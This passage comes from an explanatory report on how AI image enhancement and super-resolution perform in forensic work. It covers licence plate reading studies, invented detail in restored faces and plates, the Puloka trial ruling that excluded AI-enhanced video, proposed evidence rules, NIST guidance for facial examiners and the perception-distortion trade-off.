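| 25 pixels | 92.2% | 99.1% | 72.9% | 93.3% |
| 15 pixels | 52.9% | 83.2% | 27.9% | 62.2% |
| 12 pixels | 32.9% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 51.0% |

In the earlier study, people given a similar task at 25 pixels and moderate noise got only 33.3% of the characters right. Like Merino's small mugshots, the small image therefore held information that people couldn't use. When Lorch and colleagues covered a character with a grey patch, the network could no longer read it, which suggests that the network relied on that character's pixels rather than inferring it from the rest of the plate.

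The training data strongly affected accuracy on real plates. At 25 pixels and moderate noise, a network trained on simple artificial plates got 82.8% of characters right on other artificial plates but 39.8% on real ones. Training on more realistic artificial plates raised accuracy on real plates to 55.1%, and further training on photographs of real plates raised it to 72.9%.

Kaiser and colleagues added compression, which affects almost all surveillance footage. On artificial Czech plates 30 pixels wide with little noise, their network read 96% of characters correctly after light JPEG compression, 51% after strong compression and 12% after the most extreme compression. At 50 pixels wide, the figures were 100%, 95% and 39%.

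The network had also learned the layout of Czech plates. It often confused 8 with B in the third position, where both can occur, but never in the last four, where only digits can. On a foreign plate with a B in one of those last four positions, it would probably read the B as an 8.

### From probabilities to a list of plates

Even when accuracy per character is high, many plates will contain an error. If each of seven characters has a 95% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the whole plate is correct about 70% of the time (0.95⁷).

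A list of probabilities lets an investigator allow for this. Suppose the network is sure of five characters and gives three candidates for each of the other two. That leaves 3 × 3 = 9 plates to check, with these probabilities:

| Third character | Sixth is 3 (60%) | Sixth is 8 (30%) | Sixth is 9 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (50%) | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| B (40%) | 24% | 12% | 4% |
| 6 (10%) | 6% | 3% | 1% |

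A sharpened picture would show only one of the nine possible plates. Even if it showed the most likely one, it would be wrong 70% of the time. With the list, the investigator can look up all nine and rule out those that belong to the wrong kind of car. This is why Lorch and colleagues consider even a partial plate useful when the make and model are known. If one car in 50 is of the model in the footage, there is a 0.98⁸, or 85%, chance that none of the eight wrong plates belongs to a car of that model.

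Five candidates for each of seven positions give 5⁷ = 78,125 possible plates. At 25 pixels and moderate noise, this list would contain the right plate only about 62% of the time (0.933⁷) if errors were independent.

Errors in reading the characters on a plate are not independent in practice, because blur usually affects the whole plate. Gong and Liu (2026) report in *LP-LLM* that their program had a character error rate of 4% on 2,000 badly degraded real plates. If the errors had been independent, the program would have read about 75% of seven-character plates entirely correctly, but it read 89.4% correctly. The errors must have been concentrated in the worst images, with an average of two or three wrong characters per misread plate. An investigator who finds that one character is wrong should therefore distrust the others too.

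The list's usefulness also depends on how accurate its probabilities are. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition* (Schirrmacher, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network's uncertainty can be used to detect its mistakes. The best method ran the network five times on each plate, with some of its nodes randomly switched off, and measured how much the answers varied. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect separation of right and wrong characters scores 1, it scored about 0.96 on plates with slight speckled noise. On severely degraded plates, which a human can't read either, it scored between 0.59 and 0.72, depending on the kind of damage.

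### How a restorer draws the wrong character

On a plate 25 pixels wide, each character is about three pixels across. B and 8 differ mainly in their left-hand corners, which may be smaller than a pixel. A probability list can record 55% for B and 45% for 8, but a generative restorer has to draw one of them, and the result will look as sharp as a character the camera recorded clearly. Either character would probably pass the downscaling check.

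Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, found that super-resolution changed some characters on plates in real footage. They filmed a road at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil and collected 10,000 sequences of passing vehicles, each with five frames of the plate at its farthest and five at its closest. The distant plates were typically 35 to 49 pixels wide. The team used five super-resolution networks to double the plates' width and height, then ran GP_LPR, a plate-reading program, on the results. In the enlarged images, a W became a K, a B became an R or an H, and a Q became an O.

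| Image given to GP_LPR | All 7 characters right | At least 5 right |
|---|---|---|
| Distant plate, no super-resolution | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| SR3 | 18.4% | 68.3% |
| Real-ESRGAN, a general-purpose adversarial method | 20.2% | 71.8% |
| LCDNet, a network designed for plates | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| LCDNet, vote over five frames | 42.3% | 86.9% |
| Close-up plate | 85.2% | 99.8% |

Super-resolution clearly helped GP_LPR read plates, and so did combining several frames by taking the character read most often at each position. A better camera helped even more. With LCDNet and five frames, GP_LPR read 23.5% of plates from 1280 by 960 pixel video and 61.4% from 1920 by 1080 video.

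Good results on artificially degraded images again did not carry over. LPSRGAN, another network designed for plates, had scored 93.9% on a synthetic test but only 19.6% here.

Some restoration programs try to recognise the characters on a plate before redrawing them. In *CharDiff-LP*, Na, Park and Kim (2025) describe a program that locates each character, predicts what it is, and passes the prediction to a diffusion model, which uses it only in the area where that character belongs. On real dashcam images, text-recognition software then read about 70% of the restored plates correctly, compared with 55% for plates restored by a diffusion model without such predictions.

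Na and colleagues acknowledge that a serious reading error can lead the program to draw the wrong character. Their test is also partly circular, because the program that guesses the characters and the one that reads the finished picture are versions of the same reader, MGP-STR. The second may simply read back what the first guessed. The test also lacks a baseline showing how accurate the first reader's guesses were before the picture was drawn. An investigator who saw the crisp plate could mistake it for independent confirmation of the guess.

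Restoration that stays closer to the recorded pixels may be safer. In *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing*, Adamenko, Ben Aharon and colleagues (2026) studied plates seen from the side or from above. They tilted artificial plates by up to 89 degrees in each direction, flattened the images by computer, restored them with five networks and recorded the angles at which text-recognition software still reached 90% accuracy. With the best network, the software reached that level over about 90% of the range, but accuracy fell sharply when both angles exceeded about 80 degrees. On real plates at extreme angles, restoration raised the share of fully correct readings by plate-recognition software by 15 to 38 percentage points. In both tests, non-generative networks did better than the adversarial and diffusion models.

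### The 2026 competition on real plates

The Brazilian group and its colleagues then organised a competition that tested both approaches on the same plates (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026, *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition*). Teams received 20,000 training sequences with distant and close-up frames. The test had 3,000 new vehicles, some filmed in rain or at night, and teams received only five distant frames of each. The best of the 99 teams in the final round read 82.13% of the plates without an error, and the average was 61.3%.

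The winning team trained a super-resolution network and a reader together, but the next two teams got good results without super-resolution. The second team, with 81.73%, combined the five small frames inside its reader and got only 12 fewer plates right than the winner. The third team, with 80.17%, read each small frame directly and took a vote.

The third team's score also casts doubt on the 2.2% baseline in the earlier study. Nascimento and colleagues don't state whether they had trained GP_LPR on small plates, and a reader trained only on close-ups would do badly on distant ones. The best result from sharpening first was 61.4% with five frames at the higher video resolution, about 19 points below what the third team achieved without sharpening. The plates, readers and amount of training data differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the choice of method. But much of the apparent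 benefit of super-resolution may come from pairing it with a reader that wasn't trained on small plates.

Gong and Liu's results fit this explanation. CRNN, an older and much smaller plate reader, read 42.5% of their plates correctly without restoration and 73.5% after the best of four restoration methods. Their own program read 89.4% correctly without restoration, but it is based on a model with about seven billion parameters, so it isn't directly comparable with CRNN. They didn't test whether restoration would improve their program further.

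Super-resolution can also improve plate recognition when used as a training task, without anyone relying on the enlarged picture. Schirrmacher and colleagues trained one network to read and enlarge plates at the same time, with both tasks sharing its first layer. They report that this more than doubled recognition performance on artificial plates, probably because both tasks depend on finding the edges of characters.

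Models that read plates directly can also invent characters. Gong and Liu found that LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, tended to produce valid-looking plate numbers that the image did not support. A plate number reported without probabilities can be as misleading as a sharp image.

The competition also measured how much higher the programs' confidence was for correct readings than for wrong ones. For the third team's program, the average difference was only 2.4 percentage points, so an investigator could hardly use its confidence to spot mistakes. The program in 17th place read 77.3% of plates correctly, but its difference was 22.8 points. For police work, it might be more useful than a program that reads a few more plates but is almost as confident when it is wrong.

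The winner still misread 536 of the 3,000 plates. That accuracy is enough to find vehicles to check but not to prove which car was at the scene. Amped Software likewise offers *DeepPlate* (2024), its commercial service for reading badly degraded images of plates, only for investigative use.

### Signs, satellite images and other objects

Text on signs and labels uses a known alphabet, but its length, font and layout vary. Na and colleagues tested two super-resolution programs designed for such text, TPGSR and TCDM, on their dashcam plates. Both programs use a text-recognition program's guess at the text to guide the enlargement. With the released versions, 22% and 23% of the plates were read correctly. After further training on plates, the figures rose to 63% and 64%. A program that does well on shop signs may therefore do badly on a different kind of text without further training.

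Knowledge of common words can help complete a half-legible "pharmacy" sign, but it can also turn an unusual surname into a common one, much as the AI tool in Auckland swapped one real guitar brand for another. Unlike licence plates, signs usually aren't listed in a register that could be used to catch a plausible mistake.

In satellite images, the main limit is how much ground each pixel covers. A car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres fills about 8% of a pixel that covers 10 by 10 metres. A generative program could draw rows of cars in a car park because car parks usually contain them, whether or not any were there that day. With 30-centimetre pixels, the car would cover about 15 by 6 pixels, which might be enough to distinguish it from a lorry but not to show a small dent. Buildings and roads are easier to check than vehicles, because vehicles move and a fair test would need a sharper image taken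 at almost the same moment.

Because of the same limit, recognising a type of object is different from identifying an individual item. Cars of one model share an outline, lights and proportions, which a program can learn from pictures of other cars. If a blurred shape fits only one model, super-resolution may make the model easier to recognise. But if one car in 50 is that model, a city with 500,000 cars still has 10,000 candidates.

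Telling those 10,000 cars apart requires a plate, a dent, a sticker or a patch of worn paint. The program can't learn a particular car's dent from pictures of other cars, so the dent has to be visible in the original footage. If the footage doesn't show whether the car is dented, the restored picture may leave out a real dent or add a convincing false one.

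## A murder trial and the guidance for facial examiners

In 2024 a judge in Washington State had to decide whether jurors could see a video sharpened with a commercial AI tool. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting outside a sports bar in Des Moines, near Seattle, in September 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the defence hoped the video would show Puloka trying to calm the confrontation before shooting in self-defence.

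Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the original recording was already in evidence but had low resolution, motion blur and blocky edges. Puloka's lawyers therefore hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer, to make a clearer version with Topaz Video AI and the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro. Prosecutors objected, and Judge LeRoy McCullough held a hearing. A tool that can redraw a mouth can also redraw a hand or a gun, which matters here because the dispute was about what Puloka did, not who he was.

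### The two experts

Racherbaeumer had worked with video since 1993 and acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He testified that Topaz added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He didn't know what videos its developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque.

The state's expert, Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that Topaz had increased the number of pixels in each frame about 16-fold and that objects had not kept their original shapes and colours. The tool had "added information that was not in the original images" and removed some of the original information. It had also erased traces of compression. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others only as changes from neighbouring frames, and an analyst who knows which frames are which can tell when part of a picture may come from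 another moment. Fredericks said this analysis was impossible on the enhanced version.

Enlarging an image four times in each direction gives it sixteen times as many pixels, so about 15 in every 16 are new. Bicubic interpolation at the same magnification would add as many, which makes the pixel count a weaker objection than it sounds. Unlike generative super-resolution, though, interpolation only blends recorded pixels, using a published formula that any analyst can repeat. Fredericks also cited the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body that writes guidance for forensic analysts. It prefers nearest-neighbour enlargement for small objects, partly because the blocky result doesn't mislead viewers about how much detail the camera recorded.

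The altered shapes and colours are a more serious problem because the tool replaced something the camera had recorded, as Grok did with the eagle on the Utah suspect's shirt.

The defence could point out that many video professionals use Topaz, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that this didn't persuade McCullough. A better argument might have been that the jurors could compare both versions, with Fredericks there to explain the differences. However, the comparison wouldn't let them check the enhanced version where the original was unclear, which is mainly where they would rely on it.

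A test would have helped the defence more. Racherbaeumer could have filmed staged confrontations with a good camera, degraded the recordings to match the iPhone video, enhanced them with Topaz, and counted how often a hand or a weapon changed. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, reports that the defence offered no validation tests and no scientific publications supporting such enhancement in forensic work. Topaz Labs strongly recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal purposes.

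### What the ruling decided

McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. The court applied the Frye test, from a 1923 federal case, which requires anyone offering evidence from a novel scientific technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. McCullough decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, not film-makers. Forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

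The ruling also rested on the state's rules about expert testimony and unfair prejudice. McCullough wrote that the output used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and that arguing over how the model worked could lead to a "trial within a trial".

The trial went ahead with the original video, which another defence expert was able to use. A jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder* reports that he was sentenced to life without parole on 21 June. No one can know whether the enhanced video would have changed the verdict.

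Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, and this one depended on the evidence the two sides presented about a single tool. McCullough did not have to decide whether the enhanced video was wrong about anything that mattered to Puloka's defence. The ruling also did not cover whether police may use such a tool to look for suspects.

The Frye test also measures acceptance, which can change without the technique becoming more accurate. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the decision but thought courts might eventually accept similar technology.

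Reproducibility is a better requirement, but it isn't enough either. Resch objects that a generative tool can give different results from the same video. A laboratory could often fix this by recording the software version, the settings and the random numbers the program starts from. Another laboratory could then produce the same picture, but it would contain the same invented details.

Resch also advises asking how many versions an expert made and why they chose the one they presented. Someone who can make many versions of an unclear face or gesture can pick the one that best suits their case, and the court will see only that one. Cooper and Farid's 100 reconstructions of one senator, for example, varied widely in their likeness to him.

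A party might also try to avoid these questions by presenting the enhanced video as a copy. American federal rules generally allow a duplicate in place of the original if it is an accurate reproduction. Resch argues that a generative enhancement doesn't qualify, because it adds details to the recording and discards some of the original ones. Courts would then have to examine it as expert evidence, or at least decide whether it fairly represents the recording.

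### Later rulings and the stalled federal rule

At the end of 2025, Resch knew of no published American decision that approved generatively enhanced video as trial evidence, and no appeals court had reversed McCullough's ruling. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) warns that without a uniform standard, courts have to improvise and may reach inconsistent results.

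A more recent appeal concerned a video that AI had created from scratch. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that Christopher Pelkey's family used AI to depict him speaking at the sentencing of the man who shot him. The conviction stands, but in September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated the sentence of ten and a half years because the trial judge had relied on the video, which was not reliable.

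Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the AI figure began by saying it was a recreation, so the judge knew the video was artificial and still relied on it. The figure's words about forgiveness may have mattered more than its face, so this is only indirect evidence about enhanced images. It suggests that labelling an image as AI-made won't always stop people from giving it too much weight.

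Federal rule-makers have been working on a different gap. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button". A police officer who enhanced a suspect's face with a chatbot would be a similar witness.

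The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such evidence. After mixed public comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but didn't send it forward. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and it would require reasonable notice to the other side.

The draft's explanatory note would have courts consider whether the system's training data suits the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. Under the note, courts should usually exclude a result if no one can explain how the system reached it, but validation studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it. This suits super-resolution better than a general objection to opaque methods, because an opaque program might prove accurate when tested on known faces, and making a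 program's workings fully public doesn't prevent it from inventing facial features.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest date for any version of Rule 707 more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

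The committee is also keeping a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), in reserve. Under the draft, if a party had enough evidence that generative AI had fabricated an item "in whole or in part", the other side would have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule might cover concealed enhancement, although the committee wrote it with outright forgeries in mind.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has instead proposed extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI, as Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises. The rule generally stops witnesses from testifying about what another person told them. Under Bellin's proposal, a police officer could no longer simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit. It is less clear that an enhanced photograph would count as a statement.

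### The guidance on NIST's website

These rules apply to evidence in court, but police may use an enhanced face months earlier to search for a suspect. The guidance document on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this earlier stage.

The document names no author or issuing body. It cites standards from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) and from OSAC, an organisation of forensic science committees that NIST administers. It may have come from one of those committees, but being on NIST's website doesn't make it an official NIST standard. It says that its purpose is to raise awareness of risks, and that there is no known research on how widely investigators use generative tools with facial recognition.

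Its most useful example is a face from CCTV footage. When someone searched a gallery with the original image, the system returned the true mate, a mugshot, with a low score. They then enlarged and deblurred the face and searched again, and the true mate no longer appeared in the list of candidates. Over-sharpening had changed the shape of the mouth, and the tool had added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth.

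This one case shows that enhancement can lose a true mate, but not how often. The document doesn't give the scores, the gallery size or the candidate list length. The tests on TinyFace, where super-resolution lowered the share of true mates ranked first, are better evidence that the problem is common. NIST's document also warns of the opposite error, in which a stranger gets a high score against the enhanced face.

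The document advises "extreme caution" with generative tools but doesn't ban them. Its one firm rule is that examiners must compare a candidate with the original image, never the enhanced one, when deciding whether the candidate is a possible match.

An examiner who follows this rule can reject a stranger who resembles only the invented parts of the face, but can't identify a true mate who isn't on the candidate list. In the CCTV example, an examiner could have followed the rule, rejected every candidate from the enhanced search and still missed the right person. Agencies that use enhancement should therefore always search with the original image as well and keep both lists.

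Existing standards also treat searching and comparison separately. FISWG has one document on processing images to improve search performance and another on processing them for facial comparison. ASTM International, a standards organisation, has a practice for improving automated searches (E3445-24) and a more general guide to forensic image processing (E2825). Under the OSAC and FISWG standards, an examiner's final opinion must rest on the original image.

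The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes publishes best practice manuals on facial image comparison and on image and video enhancement. Both date from 2018, before diffusion models became common in face restoration. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code has required laboratories to validate their methods since October 2023. That general requirement may stay relevant longer than rules about particular tools.

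### The case for using enhancement only for leads

The guidance allows police to use an enhanced face to choose whom to investigate, but not to help establish that they have the right person. Police already treat anonymous tips this way. A tip can be useful even if most tips are wrong, provided officers confirm it with evidence that doesn't depend on the caller.

Enhancement sometimes finds people whom an ordinary search misses. In the Berkeley lineups, selective restoration put the true match first in 221 cases where ArcFace had failed. An agency that searches with both the original and the enhanced face can add candidates without removing any from the original list. If the original search has found nobody, refusing to try enhancement could mean abandoning a serious case.

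But this argument depends on enhanced searches finding enough true mates to justify the extra work and risk. Suppose an agency runs 100 enhanced searches after the originals have failed, and each returns 20 candidates. If five searches find the right person, the lists contain five true mates and 1,995 innocent people. An examiner who wrongly accepts 1% of the innocent people will pass on about 20 of them, or four for every true mate in the lists.

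These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. An agency can measure its own by running enhanced searches on old cases where other evidence established who was in the footage.

### Judging the original after seeing the enhancement

The rule about comparing candidates with the original relies on the examiner being able to disregard the enhanced face, which may be difficult. An examiner who has seen a sharp picture with a narrow nose may go back to the blurred original and see a narrow nose there too. The examiner would then honestly report the narrow nose as a feature of the original, although the idea came from the program.

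No study seems to have measured how seeing an invented face affects trained facial examiners. Viewers could recognise Obama in the pixelated picture because they already knew his face, which shows how much prior knowledge can add to a few pixels. An examiner who has just seen an invented face would have the wrong face in mind.

A second examiner who has never seen the enhanced version could make the comparison. That person should describe the visible features of the original before seeing any candidates, then compare it with several similar-looking people without knowing which of them the search returned. Similarly, examiners in some fingerprint laboratories record the features of a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's. The guidance requires the original image for the comparison but doesn't require a new examiner.

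Even a fresh examiner's comparison isn't fully independent of the search, because the search chose its candidates using a picture made from the same original. Suppose the original is so blurred that an examiner couldn't rule out one in every 1,000 strangers. In a gallery of a million faces, that would leave about 1,000 innocent people, and a search for similar faces is likely to return some of them. Without other evidence, the chance that any one person the examiner can't rule out is the culprit is no more than about one in 1,000.

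The comparison can therefore rule candidates out, but it can do little to confirm one when the original is poor. Confirmation then has to come from other evidence, such as phone records, a number plate or stolen goods.

### The cost of a false lead

A false lead can cause harm even if an examiner later rejects it. Officers may question an innocent person, search their home or tell their employer, and meanwhile they aren't looking for the culprit. If police put the candidate's picture in a photo lineup, a witness may pick it because it resembles the person they saw. The witness's choice then looks like independent confirmation, even though the face search selected the candidate for that resemblance.

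Police may treat a result as more than a lead even when it is labeled as one. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams even though the search report that led them to him warned that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. The case involved no generative enhancement, but replacing the poor surveillance image with a sharp face would hardly have made officers more careful.

Defence lawyers may also never learn that anyone enhanced the image. If police find a suspect through an enhanced face and then build their case on other evidence, prosecutors can show the jury the original footage without mentioning the enhancement. Resch argues in *Digital Parallel Construction* that such hidden AI processing can be more dangerous than the video a jury sees. In KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, the law professor Ryan Calo likewise says people should worry about AI in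 investigations as well as trials.

The guidance has no instruction to tell the defence when a search used an enhanced image. At a minimum, police should keep the original and enhanced images, the software settings and the candidate list from each image, and prosecutors should disclose them. The defence could then check whether the suspect appeared only in the list from the enhanced image, and whether the list from the original ranked someone else higher.

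## What the cases show about measuring reliability

A court that asks whether anyone has validated an enhancement tool will find many published tests, but most of them did not measure whether the tool helps identify people. The ones that did used very different methods.

| Case | How the images became poor | What served as the truth | Who or what judged | Different people compared? | Results by group? |
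|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | Shrinking by computer | The original photographs, for pixel scores only | People rating image quality | No | Only how often it found a face |
| UnfairFace benchmark | Shrinking by computer to 16 pixels | Race label of the original | A race classifier | No | Yes, by race |
| Velan's celebrity test | Shrinking by computer to 20 or 32 pixels | The celebrity's name | 126 volunteers | No | No |
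| Berkeley lineups | Web photographs of mixed quality | Known identity | ArcFace and FaceNet | Yes, five lookalikes | No |
| Ugail's test of Flux | Seven kinds of artificial damage | Known identity | ArcFace | Only through the precision figure | No |
| Idiap's TinyFace searches | Small when captured | Known identity | EdgeFace | Yes, a gallery of about 157,000 pictures | Only in a test without restoration |
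| Cooper and Farid's unmasking test | A mask over the lower face | Known identity | ArcFace | Yes, as a reference score | Left out of the revised paper |
| 2026 plate competition | Distant plates on a real road | The same plate close up | Match with the known number | n/a | n/a |
| Sharpened pictures from Utah | Real security camera stills | None when the pictures spread | Social media users | No | n/a |
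| Puloka trial | Real phone video | None | Two experts and a judge | n/a | n/a |

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counted as success. Suppose a program turns a blurred photo of a Black woman into a sharp portrait of a different Black woman. The people who rated faces for Menon and colleagues would have given the portrait a high score, and the classifier in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* would have counted it as correct. In a Berkeley lineup, the same portrait would fail if it looked more like one of the lookalikes than the woman in the original photo.

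The results of face-ranking tests can also depend on how many of the top candidates are counted. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, the direct feed ranked the correct face first more often than the best super-resolution system did, by 6.4 percentage points. The gap shrank to 2.8 points when any place in the top 20 counted as a success, with the direct feed at 77.0% and super-resolution at 74.2%. An examiner who reviews 20 candidates would therefore lose less accuracy from super-resolution than an automatic system that reports only the closest face.

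The type of damage also seems to matter, since Ugail found large gains on artificial blur while Idiap found losses on real small faces. But comparing percentages across studies is risky. According to the Idiap study, aligning the faces differently can change TinyFace scores by tens of points. The difference between the scores for restored and unrestored faces within one study is more informative than either score alone.

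Some results also depend on knowledge that an investigator would not have. The current version of *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* reports that selective restoration raised ArcFace's accuracy from 89.5% to 92.8%, and attributes the gain to restoring only the lineups that the classifier flagged. But restoring every failed lineup and no successful one would give almost exactly the same accuracy. Restoration corrected 31.9% of the failures, which made up 10.5% of all lineups, and 89.5 + 0.319 × 10.5 comes to about 92.8. Restoring only the flagged lineups can't have produced the same gain, because the classifier found only about half of the failures and restoration corrected just 7% of those. The paper labels its 84.4% for FaceNet as an upper bound that requires knowing which lineups failed, and the ArcFace figure seems to need the same label.

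The paper also describes restoring the pictures in the lineup but not the photograph the lineup started from. Police would do the reverse, restoring the face from the footage and leaving the mugshots alone, so the effect might be different.

### The trade-off between realism and accuracy

The tests show most consistently that a realistic face is not necessarily the right one. Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli showed in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that this is partly a mathematical limit, which better engineering cannot remove.

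They define accuracy by the average difference between the output and the true image. Realism depends only on how closely the outputs, taken as a group, resemble real images. If d is the distance between the two groups, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, the best possible observer can tell an output from a real photograph with probability

(1 + d) / 2

At d = 0, the observer can only guess whether an image is real. A program could get this perfect score by ignoring its input and showing a random photograph of someone else, so a realism score alone is not evidence of identity.

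Blau and Michaeli proved that, whenever the input doesn't fully determine the image, the best achievable realism never improves as the required accuracy rises. This holds however the difference from the true image is measured, including with face embeddings, though the trade-off may be milder for some measures. The trade-off is steepest at the extremes, so a program whose images are already very realistic has to give up a lot of accuracy for a little more realism. A program far from the limit can still improve on both.

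For squared error, they also worked out the most that perfect realism needs to cost. Let X be the true image and m the average of all the images that could have produced the input, weighted by how probable each one is. Let V be the average squared distance between those images and m. For any single guess a, the average squared error is

E‖a − X‖² = ‖a − m‖² + V

where E means the average over the possible true images. The error is smallest when the guess is m itself, the blurry average, and it is then V. Now suppose the program draws a sharp image X̂ at random from the same possibilities, with the same probabilities. The average squared error becomes

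E‖X̂ − X‖² = E‖X̂ − m‖² + E‖X − m‖² − 2E[(X̂ − m) · (X − m)] = V + V − 0 = 2V

The last term is zero because, for a given input, the program's draw is independent of the true image. The random draw therefore doubles the minimum squared error, as it did in the two-pixel example. PSNR is logarithmic, so this doubling lowers it by 10 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 decibels.

A method never needs to lose more than 3 decibels to be perfectly realistic, and some may lose less. PULSE scored 3.9 decibels below FSRNet, the most accurate method in its evaluation. It therefore seems to have given up more accuracy than realism required, though averaged scores allow only a rough comparison.

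A similar calculation applies to face recognition. Embeddings usually have a length of 1, so their similarity score is their dot product. Suppose an ideal system works directly from the small image and chooses the embedding that best fits all the possible faces, with an average similarity of r to the true one. If a restorer instead draws one of the possible faces at random, its average similarity to the true face is r², so 0.8 falls to 0.64 and 0.5 falls to 0.25. A real system trained only on sharp faces may do so badly on the small image that it does better with a randomly drawn sharp face. This helps explain why restoration may help a weak recogniser and harm a strong one.

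*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how researchers have extended this framework to image compression, where the number of stored bits limits how accurate and realistic the result can be.

### Uncertainty and invented detail

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, studied how unpredictable a restorer's errors are. They started with the uncertainty that the input leaves about the true image, whatever program someone uses:

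inherent uncertainty = (1 / 2πe) × exp(2h / d)

Here d is the number of values in the image and h is the entropy of the true image given the input, a measure of how widely the possible images spread. The formula converts this entropy into something like a variance, which is zero if the input determines the image completely.

The team proved that the lowest achievable uncertainty of the error rises from this inherent level to at least twice that level as the outputs become perfectly realistic. In their simplest example, the program recovers one number from a noisy reading. Perfect realism doubles the uncertainty, but a small departure from it, 0.1 on the scale they use, lowers the factor to about 1.4, so much of the increase comes from the last bit of realism.

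They also compared super-resolution methods on photographs shrunk by a factor of four. No method combined low uncertainty with high visual quality. Nobody can reliably compute the entropy of errors in whole images, so they measured uncertainty with an upper bound on that entropy, calculated from the covariance of the errors.

Resch cites this analysis in advice to defence lawyers and concludes that as generative models make images look more real, they "necessarily become more uncertain". That conclusion is too strong because the theorem limits the best possible program at each level of realism, so a well-designed sharp restorer can still be more accurate than a poor blurry one. The theorem also doesn't give an error rate for any particular video.

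Entropy measures uncertainty by how much the errors vary, so adding the same mistake to every output doesn't change it. A program that ignored its input and always drew the same stranger's face would have the lowest possible uncertainty. It wouldn't meet Cohen and colleagues' definition of realistic, which requires the outputs for each input to vary as much as the possible true images do. But an investigator who saw only one sharp output couldn't tell that the program failed this requirement.

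### Measures for when nobody knows the truth

Investigators have no true image to compare with the output. The downscaling check needs only the input, but many wrong faces pass it. With real footage, nobody knows the camera's exact blur and compression, so the check may also reject the right face.

An investigator can also run the restorer several times and see how much the faces differ. The calculation above supports this method. If a program draws from the possible images with the right probabilities, two of its outputs differ by 2V on average, as much as each differs from the truth, so the spread of the outputs would give the average error.

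Real programs may have the wrong probabilities. Suppose a program's outputs vary around an average m̂ with variance V̂. Then

spread between two outputs = 2V̂

error against the truth = V̂ + V + ‖m̂ − m‖²

If V = 100, an ideal program has a spread and an error of 200 each. A program that draws nearly the same wrong face every time might have V̂ = 1 and a squared distance of 150 between m̂ and m, which gives a spread of 2 but an error of 251.

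After training on UnfairFace, PULSE turned about 97% of the nearly featureless average faces into white ones. Any two outputs would therefore both be white about 94% of the time (0.97²), although "white" was the correct label for only one in seven of the average faces. Pixel2Style2Pixel gives a single output for each input, so measuring its spread requires slightly altering the input.

A large spread among outputs is still a useful warning, as with the senator whose 100 reconstructions ranged from a poor likeness to a fair one. In enhanced video, each frame can serve as another output, and Resch advises lawyers to look for tattoos, logos or jewellery that change shape between frames. Comparing different restorers is better than running one repeatedly, but many of them were trained on the same FFHQ photographs and may make the same mistakes.

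Hallucination scores measure invented detail more directly. The score in *VHA* is based on questions about the output and the true photograph. An image-reading model assigns a probability to an answer that fits one picture, and the score measures how much that probability falls when the model is given the other picture instead.

The team tested VHA on 540 outputs from six generative methods, which 200 people had rated for hallucination. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement on the ranking and 0 is none, VHA's agreement with the raters was 0.62, compared with 0.16 for PSNR and 0.08 for LPIPS. This is a clear improvement on the standard scores, and an agency could use VHA to choose a tool. It could not use VHA to check an unknown suspect's face, because the questions cover only objects, text, colours, shapes and textures, and a restored face could keep the brown eyes and short beard and still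 look like someone else.

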